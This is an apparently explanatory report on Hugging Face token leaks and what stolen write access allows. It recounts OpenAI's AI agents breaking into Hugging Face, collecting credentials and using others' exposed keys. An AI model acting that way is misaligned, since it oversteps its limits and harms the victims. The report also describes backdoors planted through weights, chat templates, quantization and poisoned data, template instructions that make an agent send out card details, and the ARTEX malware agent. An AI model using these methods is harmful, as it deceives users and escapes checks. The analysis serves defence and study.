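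### The more detailed disclosure of July 2026

Hugging Face published much more about a July 2026 intrusion than about the 2024 one. AI models belonging to OpenAI attacked the company from July 9 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on July 21, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in its dataset-processing software, which let them run code on one of the company's machines. They then gained wider rights on that machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Wiz had followed a similar path in 2024, starting with a malicious model.

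Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which helped identify the credentials involved. It found that the attackers had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials used by its own services, and it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. Eleven days later it added a technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face again advised users to replace their access tokens, and this time also to review recent account activity. In 2024 it had given affected users similar advice about replacing credentials, but no comparable account of what the intruder had done.

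## Where tokens are still exposed, by the counts of 2026

A token can leak without anyone breaking into Hugging Face. Researchers keep finding tokens in source code, public datasets and container images, and in 2026 they also described leaks through logs and running applications. Anyone who finds a token in one of these places has reason to check the others, because developers often copy code and data between them.

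Like Lasso's, most of the published counts come from companies that sell security products, so it is worth looking at what each company counted.

### Source code and notebooks

The largest counts still come from public code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new credentials of all kinds in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. In a separate article on AI services, GitGuardian counted over 130,000 Hugging Face leaks, about the same as the year before.

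Many tokens leak because a developer pastes one into a script to make it work and later publishes the script. Tokens also commonly leak through .env files, which are plain text files of passwords and settings that should stay on the developer's computer. If the developer forgets to exclude the file, Git uploads it with everything else.

Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* reports that a month-long search of thousands of public repositories found hundreds of working credentials. Hugging Face tokens were the most common kind in Python scripts, .env files and notebooks, though Wiz did not publish a count of them. Notebooks contained more leaked credentials than any other file type. A notebook stores code and its output together, so a developer can load a token safely from a settings file, print it to check that it loaded, and save the printed token without noticing. Git can ignore a whole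 notebook, but it has no simple setting to ignore only the output.

Searching the current files in a company's repositories is not enough. For Wiz's *Exposure Report*, researchers looked at companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, and found verified leaks at 65% of those with a presence on GitHub. They searched:

- the full commit history
- forks, which are copies of a repository under other accounts, including deleted ones
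- gists, which are short pieces of code that people share on GitHub
- the logs of automated jobs
- the personal repositories of employees and contributors

One Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 of a company's private models. GitHub may still show a deleted fork's commits to anyone who knows their hashes. Another company had a leak even though it had no public repositories, only 14 members with their own accounts.

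Old commits are worth searching because many leaked credentials keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64% still worked. This figure covers all services, so the share for Hugging Face tokens could be quite different.

Companies should also search places that outsiders cannot see, including developers' computers. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of the incidents it recorded occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. In data that malware had stolen from 6,943 machines, each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

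The Hub's own repositories contain tokens as well. Gu and colleagues collected 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face and two similar platforms, Replicate and ModelScope, between September 2024 and December 2025. They found 3,418 different credentials written into the applications' code or container images, including 125 Hugging Face tokens. They did not report testing whether these tokens still worked.

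Most of the 3,418 were in the source code of Spaces, which Hugging Face scans for credentials. Gu and colleagues concluded that the scanner had missed them. That may be true of some, but when Hugging Face detects a credential, it often just emails the owner, and many owners seem to ignore the email.

### Public datasets

The largest search of the Hub itself covered every public dataset. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, scanned 187 million files and found 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets. Most were for services other than Hugging Face, including 8,594 working database logins.

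Only 787 were Hugging Face tokens. Of these, Ayrey counted 237 with write access and 70 with admin rights in an organization. He did not say whether these groups overlap, so between 237 and 307 tokens could change something on the Hub.

Most of the tokens got into the datasets by accident and without their owners' involvement. People who build training datasets often download huge amounts of public code and web pages, along with any tokens in them. Of the Hugging Face tokens that Truffle Security could trace, about 700 had ended up in somebody else's dataset this way. Another 63 were in datasets that the token's owner had published. In one case, the head of product at an AI infrastructure startup had left a token with write access in the company's benchmark dataset.

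Chat logs are a newer route for leaks. People paste working code into chatbots, including the keys in it, and some researchers publish collections of these conversations. One key for Infura, a service for blockchain developers, got into a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and then into 1,131 datasets.

Such copying is common because people make new datasets by filtering and combining old ones. About 44% of the live credentials appeared in more than one dataset, and 19,380 appeared in at least ten. If an owner persuades one publisher to delete a token but does not revoke it, a working token may therefore still be exposed in other datasets.

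The date of Truffle Security's counts is not entirely clear. The post is dated June 1, 2026, but it mentions "the OpenAI and Hugging Face news", apparently the attack that Hugging Face disclosed in July. Someone presumably revised the text after publication and may also have updated the numbers.

The scan also left out the Hub's Storage Buckets. Ayrey wrote that Truffle Security had since scanned them and found many more keys, but he did not say how many.

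### Container images

Developers often publish container images for others to run, and *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) explains how credentials get into them. A developer typically builds an image by copying in a whole project folder, and if that folder contains a .env file, the image does too. Some developers instead write a token into the Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building the image. The token can then appear in the image's public description even if no file inside the image contains it.

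Deleting a file that contains a token may not remove the token from a Docker image. Docker stores an image as a stack of layers, each recording the changes from one build step. If one step copies a token in and a later step deletes it, the finished application cannot access the token, but anyone who downloads the image can extract it from the earlier layer.

In *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, Pagani and Ivanov (2026) report a scan they did for the security company Binarly. They searched images layer by layer from more than 90,000 accounts on Docker Hub, the main public site for container images, and confirmed 199 working credentials, including 23 Hugging Face tokens. They chose popular accounts and those connected with large companies, so the result is weak evidence about Docker Hub as a whole.

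Images can also spread a token between applications. Gu and colleagues found a Hugging Face token belonging to Replicate's official account in the image of one of Replicate's own applications and in the images of 76 applications by other developers. Replicate copies an application's code when a user trains a new model with it, which may be how the token spread. The 76 developers had not been careless and probably did not know that their images contained the token.

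Spaces have images too, and Gu and colleagues could download them for 713,613 of the 938,602 Spaces they studied. An owner who has removed a token from a Space's repository should therefore check the image as well.

### Application logs

Gu and colleagues found that any Hugging Face user could read the log of any public Space, even though Hugging Face shows the button for opening the log only to the Space's developers. The Hub would give anyone a temporary pass to a public Space, and the log service accepted it. Hugging Face had not fixed this when the researchers wrote their paper for ACM CCS 2026, a computer security conference.

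Hugging Face masks its own tokens in these logs, so the main risk is to other secrets. Gu and colleagues counted 132,853 Spaces, or 14%, that used a total of 253,755 secrets. They could count them because Hugging Face publishes the names of a Space's secrets, but not their values, so that people who duplicate the Space know which secrets to supply.

Far fewer Spaces print their secrets. The researchers wrote a program that traced whether a secret's value could reach a command that writes to the log, and it flagged 936 Spaces. They checked a random sample of 500 by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, or 18.8%. Some of the others printed only the first few characters of a key.

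If the same share holds for all the flagged Spaces, the number of real leaks is about 936 × 0.188 = 176. Allowing for sampling error, it is probably between 155 and 200. The paper's list of contributions includes all 936 as "credential leaks", which overstates the result about fivefold.

The program also missed some leaks. Gu and colleagues checked 100 applications that it had not flagged, all of which used secrets, wrote to a log and could run system commands. Two of them leaked a secret. They considered this a low rate, but about 30,000 unflagged applications used secrets and wrote to a log. If 2% of those leaked, that would add roughly 600 cases. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the rate among the other applications may well be lower, but the true total could be considerably higher than 176.

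Logs can also expose Hugging Face tokens indirectly. Dev Mode lets developers edit a running Space from their browser. Access depends on a temporary credential in the web address, and popular web server software writes that address to the log. Gu and colleagues found 15 public Spaces that leaked their Dev Mode credentials this way. Anyone who read the log before the credential expired could have opened the editor and read the Space's secrets, including any Hugging Face token masked in the log.

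### Running applications

Some applications expose tokens to their visitors. The Gradio file-reading flaws could do this on outdated Spaces, and the flaw Tenable reported in February 2026 could do it in self-hosted Gradio applications.

Gradio includes a button that lets visitors log in with their Hugging Face accounts. Outside Spaces, Gradio replaced the real login with an imitation. When a visitor opened the login address, the application put the Hugging Face token stored on the server into the visitor's session cookie, which the visitor could easily decode to read the token.

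The flaw does little harm on a developer's own laptop, where the visitor and the token's owner are the same person, but on a server open to the internet, any stranger could take the owner's token by visiting one page. It affected applications that used the login features in Gradio versions from 4.16.0 up to, but not including, 6.6.0.

Tenable rated the flaw's severity as high. The official vulnerability record describes the same theft but gives the flaw a score of 0, the lowest possible. The score looks like a mistake, and a team that prioritizes updates by severity score could easily have skipped the fix. No published count shows how many applications were affected.

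Mistakes in an application's own code can have similar results. Gu and colleagues flagged 1,442 places where a visitor's input might reach a command that runs on the server. They checked 300 and confirmed 83, which suggests that about 400 of the 1,442 are real flaws. One of the vulnerable Spaces held a Hugging Face token among its secrets, and another put its visitors' own Hugging Face tokens at risk.

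They also found 139,475 applications using versions of Gradio with known flaws that could let visitors run code. They identified these by version number alone, and many may not be exploitable in practice.

### Why the totals do not form a trend

It is tempting to compare these counts with the 1,681 tokens from 2023 to see whether the problem is getting better or worse.

| Source | Where it looked | Hugging Face tokens | Only working tokens? |
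|---|---|---|---|
| Lanyado, 2023 | Search results on GitHub and the Hub | 1,681 | Yes |
| GitGuardian | Public GitHub commits in 2025 | Over 130,000 | No |
| Ayrey | Public datasets on the Hub | 787 | Yes |
| Gu and colleagues | Code and images of applications on three platforms | 125 | No test reported |
| Pagani and Ivanov | Images from selected Docker Hub accounts | 23 | Yes |

Lasso's count of 1,681 covers code and a few types of file on the Hub, while Truffle Security's count of 787 covers only datasets, so the drop does not mean that leaks have halved. GitGuardian's figure of 130,000 probably includes many tokens that their owners had already revoked, so it does not mean that leaks have multiplied. GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token* explains that the company can test whether a Hugging Face token works but does not require this before raising an alert.

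Counts of exposed keys on Docker Hub depend heavily on the method. Morag scanned images uploaded in November 2025 and reported almost 4,000 exposed keys for AI services, including Hugging Face. Pagani and Ivanov reported 81 from a scan published in 2026. They chose accounts differently from Morag and counted only keys they had confirmed as working, whereas Morag did not report how many of the AI keys he found still worked.

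Testing shows only whether a token works on the day of the test. A token that fails may have worked for months after it leaked, and an attacker could have used it then. Counts of live tokens therefore leave out some past leaks that an investigator would still need to examine.

The counts cannot be added together either. A token published on GitHub in 2025 could also be in several datasets and a container image, and so appear in three of the totals.

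The best evidence of a trend is GitGuardian's comparison of 2025 with 2024, which covers the same site in both years. Leaks of Hugging Face tokens stayed about level while public commits grew by 43%, so the rate per commit fell by roughly 30%. GitHub's automatic scanning may have helped, though GitGuardian did not test this for these tokens.

Even this rate is uncertain. In 2025, 130,000 leaks across 1.94 billion public commits would be about 67 per million commits, but GitGuardian reports 114 per million on its undated page about Hugging Face tokens. The two figures may cover different periods or count repeated copies of a token differently.

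## What write access to a model or a Space would let an attacker do

Ayrey's search of public datasets found between 237 and 307 working tokens that allowed changes to something on the Hub. An attacker with a token that covers a popular model could replace its files at an address that downloaders already trust. Depending on which file the attacker changes and what software opens it, the changed file may run code on the downloader's computer or only alter the model's answers, which can be much harder to notice.

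### Code that runs on the downloader's computer

Many models, especially older ones, store their weights in pickle, the format that Wiz's researchers used to run code on Hugging Face's machines. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call almost any Python function. Opening the file can therefore run code chosen by its author, with the permissions of the person or server that opened it. That code could read saved passwords and keys, including Hugging Face tokens that give access to more repositories.

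People have uploaded such files for years. In 2024 the software company JFrog flagged around 100 models on the Hub, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. About a fifth of them opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's machine. Many of the 100 may have been security researchers' tests. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a later case, in which a 10.2 KB pickle file with no real weights was downloaded 108 times in three days. Hugging Face scans files at every commit, as its *Malware Scanning* explains, but its scanners had either passed this one or not yet finished.

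Attackers have fewer ways to exploit pickle files than they used to. PyTorch, the library behind most pickle weight files, now opens them by default in a restricted mode that accepts ordinary weight data and refuses arbitrary function calls. This default, in place since version 2.6, blocks the pickle files in a campaign that JFrog uncovered in November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An attacker now needs a victim who has an older version of PyTorch, has turned the restriction off, or uses another tool that opens pickle files without it.

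The safetensors format prevents this attack. A safetensors file holds a short description of the numbers (their names, shapes and positions) followed by the numbers. It has no place for a function call, so the loading program has nothing to run.

However, safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models have an unusual design that needs custom Python code, which is stored in the repository and referenced in the model's configuration file. Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most people use to load language models, runs this code only if the user sets trust_remote_code to True, as Hive Security notes. The code then runs before any weights are read, so the format of the weights makes no difference.

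The campaign JFrog found used this route. An AI agent called ARTEX, built to attack computer systems, published a fake Llama model that hid credential-stealing code in custom Python files, two pickle files and a chat template. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with custom code and no weights. Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning because the second model contained no pickle file. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. The only known victim was the agent, which uploaded its own keys when it tested the malware on its machine.

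The default setting protects users better against strangers than against an attacker with a stolen token. A user who sets trust_remote_code approves whatever code the repository contains each time the program downloads it. A company might read a well-known developer's code in January, find it harmless and set the option. If an attacker replaced the code in June, the company's program would run the new version without further approval. The company could prevent this by pinning the commit it read. An attacker would do best with a model that requires the option, because users of models that Transformers supports directly have no reason to set it.

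Chat templates can also run code in some software. A chat template is a small program, usually written in a language called Jinja, that turns a conversation into the text a model reads. Transformers runs these templates in a sandbox that blocked the ARTEX template, but ThreatRoundup warns that some servers use Jinja without a sandbox. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier flaw of this kind in llama-cpp-python, a popular tool for running models locally. The tool's developers fixed the flaw in 2024.

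An attacker can also ask people to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model's page whose main change was instructions to run a program included in the repository. On Windows, the program downloaded malware that stole passwords. No setting in Transformers can prevent this, because the user starts the program directly. An attacker with a stolen write token could add the same instructions to the genuine page.

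### Weights that hold a false fact or a backdoor

An attacker who changes only the numbers in the weights gets past all these defaults, because no code needs to run.

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin showed how an attacker could tamper with a model by editing GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI. They used ROME, a method for changing one fact in a trained model. ROME replaces the weight matrix W of one layer with W + uvᵀ, where the vector v matches a chosen subject and the vector u encodes the new answer. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but still answered another question correctly.

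Huynh and Hardouin then ran both versions of the model on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a toxicity test is unlikely to catch a false claim about the moon landing. But it does show that a good score on one test is little evidence that nobody has tampered with the model elsewhere. Huynh and Hardouin had a product to promote, since they worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from. In a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, Huynh later called the model mostly educational and of little impact.

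In 2023, Mithril Security published its PoisonGPT model under the name EleuterAI, without the h, and told readers that only EleutherAI's administrators could upload to the real address. Later that year, Lasso reported leaked tokens with write access to EleutherAI's organization. An attacker with one of those tokens could have uploaded a tampered model to the real address.

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to everyone who asked. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested whether an AI model could add a backdoor by editing another model's weights directly. They gave the editing model the weights and a description of the backdoor they wanted, but no examples from the task. It could not run the target model or use the usual training calculations.

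One target was a version of Qwen2.5 with about 494 million weights that sorted news articles into four categories. The backdoor was meant to make it label any article containing the word "flag" as sports. The researchers tested the backdoor by appending the word to 1,710 articles on other subjects, and measured ordinary accuracy on 7,600 unaltered articles. The table compares edits by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older method of retraining on poisoned examples.

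| Starting model | How the backdoor was added | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the news task | Edited by GPT-6 Astra | 72.70% | 73.40% | 0.07% |
| Trained on the news task | Edited by GPT-6 Astra | 94.79% | 94.50% | 0.02% |
| Trained on the news task | Poisoned retraining | 94.79% | 94.02% | 99.84% |

All three backdoors worked on all 1,710 articles. In the second row, accuracy fell by about 22 articles out of 7,600. Out of 3,990 ordinary articles, the model also mislabeled roughly ten more as sports than before. Nobody running a routine accuracy test would find either change suspicious. But a comparison with the original file would reveal the edit immediately, because 119,300 numbers would differ.

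The experiment has clear limits. The other two targets were small image classifiers, and the Qwen model chose among four labels instead of writing freely. Of the five AI models that tried the task, only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. The AI editor may also change little in practice, since the poisoned retraining needed less than 12 GiB of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. The editor mainly removed the need for training data and expertise. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could already replace the weights, which a stolen write token would allow.

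In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) studied backdoors in 18 models with between 124 million and 31.3 billion weights. In some experiments, the models produced text formatted as commands for outside software, but Tanveer did not establish that any software would have carried them out. Tanveer's detection method combines several checks, including comparing weights, searching for triggers and examining the model's internal activity. The weight comparison requires a clean copy of the model.

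Testing can also miss a backdoor when people test one version of a model and run another. Many users run quantized models, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack on GGUF, a popular format for such models, that exploits the rounding. The model behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantizes it. The researchers demonstrated the attack on three language models and nine types of GGUF quantization. An owner who tests only the full-precision files could approve a model that is harmful in the form most hobbyists use.

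### Chat templates, tokenizers and configuration files

A chat template can also change a model's answers without running any forbidden code. Templates can contain conditions, so an attacker can add a hidden instruction that appears only when the user's message includes a certain phrase. The instruction reaches the model as though it came from the application's operator, whose instructions the model normally follows.

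Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models from seven families. They altered the templates inside GGUF files, which package a model's weights and template together, by adding a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely".

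Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when models used the altered template and the trigger was present. The errors were not obvious. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood, in an equally confident tone.

Without the trigger phrase, the original and altered templates give the model exactly the same text, so an ordinary accuracy test cannot detect the change unless one of its questions includes the phrase. A template backdoor is therefore harder to detect with ordinary tests than an edit to the weights, which usually changes other answers at least slightly.

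In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address the attacker chose. The model did so 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's summary gives success rates above 80%, which is true only of the first two. No model included the address under any other condition.

The consequences are more serious when a model can take actions. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a shopping task and an altered template that responded to the checkout page. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. They also tested three models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. The attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases on two models, and in 19% on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often stuck to the user's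 request or ran out of room while reasoning, so the researchers did not consider its lower rate evidence of a real defense.

Most defenses in these tests looked for malicious instructions in emails, web pages or the user's message, so they missed instructions added by the template. On a second benchmark, one defense reduced the success rate for Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed at all its legitimate tasks. The altered files also passed Hugging Face's automated scans.

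A template is readable text, so users can check it fairly easily. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing it line by line with the template in the original developer's repository. This works against the attacker they had in mind, who republishes an altered copy elsewhere. It would fail against someone with a stolen token, who could add the backdoor to the developer's own repository. The user would then need to compare the template with an older commit or a separately stored copy.

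The attack can also be carried out without GGUF files. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes hiding instructions in the template that comes with a model's tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. An attacker who altered the tokenizer itself could make the model misread words, though a crude change would garble ordinary answers and attract attention. A template can do harm even without hidden instructions. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier research in which models complied with requests they would otherwise have refused when the conversation format differed from the one used in training.

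Criminals have begun using altered templates. In November 2026 the security group malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the Hub and found five malicious GGUF models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026). People had downloaded them 2,428 times. Two began each reply with a command that would install malware if the user pasted it into a Windows terminal. The other three were designed to make AI agents download and run a script.

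The owner of the two models with the pasted command first uploaded them with clean templates, then added the harmful instructions four days later, when people were already downloading the files. An attacker with a stolen token could do the same to somebody else's model. Five models out of 3.27 million is a very low rate, but a scan for suspicious patterns in templates could miss carefully disguised ones.

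### Copying, deleting and renaming repositories

Copying private models requires only read permission, so many more leaked tokens allow it than allow any of the changes above. The tokens Lasso found in 2023 gave access to over 10,000 private models. Revoking a token stops further downloads but doesn't remove copies an attacker has already made.

A stolen copy can be valuable in itself, and it also lets an attacker prepare and test an altered version before using a write token. Private repositories may also contain other credentials. GitGuardian found credentials in internal code repositories almost six times as often as in public ones, and people may be similarly careless with private repositories on the Hub.

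The write role also allows deleting and renaming repositories, and a classic write token presumably does too. If an attacker did either, programs that fetch the model every time they start could fail. This is a poor way to attack downloaders because it draws attention immediately, but it could suit somebody who wants to embarrass or extort the owner. Deletion can also be harder to repair than a bad commit, because it normally removes the repository's Git history, so the owner needs another copy of the files.

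Deleting a whole organization can create a different danger. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the names of deleted organizations on the Hub became available again. A stranger could register an old name, recreate a model at its former address and supply files to any program that still requested it. A thief with an ordinary write token could not make an address available to outsiders this way, because deleting a repository does not release the organization's name.

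### How a write token can expose a Space's secrets

A Space's code can read its secrets, even though the settings page hides them. An attacker with write access can therefore push new code that sends the secrets to another server, without exploiting any flaw in the application or in Hugging Face's software.

Mara's Space, for example, held three secrets, one of them a Hugging Face token. If she leaks a fine-grained token that can change only that Space, an attacker could use it to collect all three secrets. If the stored Hugging Face token is a classic write token, the attacker can then change every repository that Mara can, even though the leaked token was limited to one.

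The earlier formula for a token's reach therefore leaves out part of the risk. A fuller version is

total reach = reach of the leaked token ∪ reach of every secret in the Spaces it can change.

If one of those secrets is another Hugging Face token, the investigator has to repeat the calculation for that token. Gu and colleagues counted an average of about 1.9 secrets per Space among Spaces that use them, so a single leaked token could easily expose several other services.

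The attack works only if the token can change a Space that has secrets, and if the new code runs and can reach the attacker's server. Pushing the code adds a commit to the history and restarts the application, so an attentive owner might notice. But the attacker may already have the secrets by then, and revoking the leaked token would not invalidate them.

An attacker who leaves the altered Space running can also collect whatever visitors enter. That could include documents or passwords, or the visitors' own Hugging Face tokens if the application asks for them.

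### The hijacked conversion service

A researcher can sometimes get code into a Space without a stolen token. In February 2024 the AI security company HiddenLayer showed that it could run code inside one of Hugging Face's own Spaces, which held the token of a trusted account. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes the method.

The Space converted pickle models to safetensors. Anyone could enter the address of a public model, including somebody else's. The Space converted the weights, and a Hugging Face account named SFconvertbot proposed adding the new file to the model's repository.

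The service had to open a pickle file to convert it, and it didn't stop code in the file from running. HiddenLayer submitted a model containing such code, which ran inside the service. The researchers saw in the service's source code that it kept the bot's token in an environment variable, and they confirmed that their own code could contact an outside server. This would have been enough to steal the token, but they chose not to.

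A thief could have used the token to propose changes to any public repository in the bot's name. Someone with write access to the repository would still have had to accept each proposal, but that was probably a weak safeguard because the account belonged to Hugging Face and appeared to be offering a security improvement. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some. One of the Google models had 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. Reviewers also had little chance of spotting a problem by eye, since a weights file is a long list of numbers.

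HiddenLayer also described how an attacker could alter the running service so that it tampers with every model it converts afterwards. The evidence for this is less direct, because the researchers tested it only in a Space they had built to resemble the service, where their changes survived a page refresh. People who converted private models also had to give the service their own token, which an attacker inside it could have taken.

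The weakness was already partly known. *EleutherAI Security Assessment*, Trail of Bits' March 2023 review of the safetensors library, listed code execution in the PyTorch conversion utility among its findings, and the service used conversion code from the same project. HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing and advised owners to check their repositories for tampering. It said someone might already have used the flaw, but did not report finding any altered models.

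The service was meant to make models safer, and the safetensors format itself did not fail. The format prevents a weights file from running code, but users cannot tell from it whether the weights are the ones the developer produced.

### Whether anyone has altered a known model with a stolen token

No public report up to early December 2026 seems to document an attacker using a stolen Hugging Face token to alter a well-known model. Lasso's researchers came close in 2023 when they used a leaked token to create an empty repository in Meta's organization, but they did not change an existing model.

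The July 2026 intrusion is the most obvious place to look for such a case, because OpenAI's agents obtained several of Hugging Face's internal credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post, adds that the company found no unauthorized commit in its software supply chain. The post rightly points out that this does not prove the agents were unable to make one.

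OpenAI identified outside parties whose publicly exposed credentials its agents had used to further the attack. So attackers do use credentials that other people expose, at least when the attackers are AI agents, but this does not come close to showing that anyone has replaced a popular model's weights.

The known malicious or deliberately altered models came from accounts that the uploaders controlled themselves. Some used names that resembled a real developer's.

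| Case | Account used | What the uploader supplied | Reported downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Misspelled version of EleutherAI | Weights with a false fact | Not given |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | Uploader's own | Pickle file that ran code | 108 |
| Fake OpenAI privacy filter, May 2026 | Uploader's own, with a copied model page | Script that fetched malware | About 244,000, probably inflated |
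| Models found by malspark, November 2026 | Two accounts belonging to the uploaders | Harmful chat templates | 2,428 |
| ARTEX models, November 2026 | Uploader's own | Custom code, pickle files and a chat template | Not given; no outside victim known |

*Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a related trick. A researcher created an organization that appeared to belong to a company, and the company's employees joined it and uploaded private models. As the owner, the researcher could read and change all of the models, and embedded remote-control software in one. This was not token theft either, since the employees uploaded the models voluntarily, but it gave the researcher much the same access.

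Attackers usually create their own accounts, perhaps because this is free and does not require finding a token, but they then have to attract users. The fake privacy filter reached the top of the Hub's trending list with 667 likes, but HiddenLayer found that 657 came from accounts whose names followed two patterns that looked automatically generated. Attackers have good reason to want a stolen token for a popular model because the model already has real users.

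The lack of documented cases is some evidence against crude attacks, because a scanner or one of the many users would probably notice password-stealing malware in one of the most popular models. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor with a rare trigger, which might never cause a visible failure. An owner who found an unexplained commit could also reverse it and revoke the token without telling anyone.

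## What write access to a dataset would let an attacker do

An attacker can also change a model without touching its files by altering the data that somebody will use to train it, which is called data poisoning. Lasso's 2023 search found tokens with write access to 14 widely downloaded datasets, so attackers could have had the necessary access. It is less clear whether they could have used it to change a model, because other people would have to train one on the altered data.

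### From an edited row to a changed model

Suppose organization A publishes a dataset of ten million questions and answers, and an attacker finds Mara's classic write token. The attacker alters 250 rows so that questions containing a certain phrase always have a bad answer, and pushes the change to the main branch. The change has no effect until a developer downloads the new version, trains a model on it and releases the model. That could take months, and the attack can fail at any step.

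| Step | What has to happen | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A developer fetches the dataset after the change | The developer already has a copy or has pinned an older commit |
| Selection | The altered rows stay in the training data | The developer uses only a sample, or filters the rows out |
| Training | The model learns the bad behavior | There are too few altered rows |
| Later training | The behavior survives | Further training on clean data weakens or removes it |
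| Use | Somebody's question contains the trigger | The phrase never comes up |

Sampling alone could defeat a small attack, because a developer who trains on a random tenth of the ten million rows would pick up only about 25 of the attacker's 250.

Filtering can remove far more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages and followed it through the steps developers use to prepare web text for training. Of the pages where the planted text survived extraction, only 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality. Removing duplicate pages made no difference, probably because each comment sat on a different page, but it would remove more of an attacker's text if they added 250 identical rows to a dataset. Having a language model rewrite the text before training,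 as some developers do, removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

The 5.5% figure is probably too low for a dataset on the Hub. Many hosted datasets have already been through such filtering, and developers who download them may not filter them again, so an attacker with a write token can add rows after the filters have run. Graf and colleagues estimate that text planted on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. An attacker without a token would therefore need to plant text on about 250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 192,000 pages to get 250 through, while an attacker with a token could add 250 rows in one commit.

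Researchers had already found cheaper ways to poison particular datasets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied ten datasets that list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. Some addresses were on expired domains that anyone could buy. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers also described editing Wikipedia just before its scheduled snapshots, so that a bad edit would stay in the snapshot even after volunteers reversed it on the site. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

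To defend against the first attack, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the image does. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the idea. Hashes work well against someone who buys an old domain, but less well against someone with a write token, who could replace them along with the data if both are in the same repository. A write token would also let the attacker change the captions, which the buyer of a domain cannot do.

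### How much poison is needed

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Researchers used to describe the amount needed as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models should be harder to attack because they train on more text. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

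The team trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models were generally trained on more clean text, with the largest getting over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began like an ordinary document, then gave a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

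The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task, took even fewer poisoned examples to corrupt. Between 50 and 90 were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. This result may matter more for the Hub, where many datasets are small collections meant for fine-tuning.

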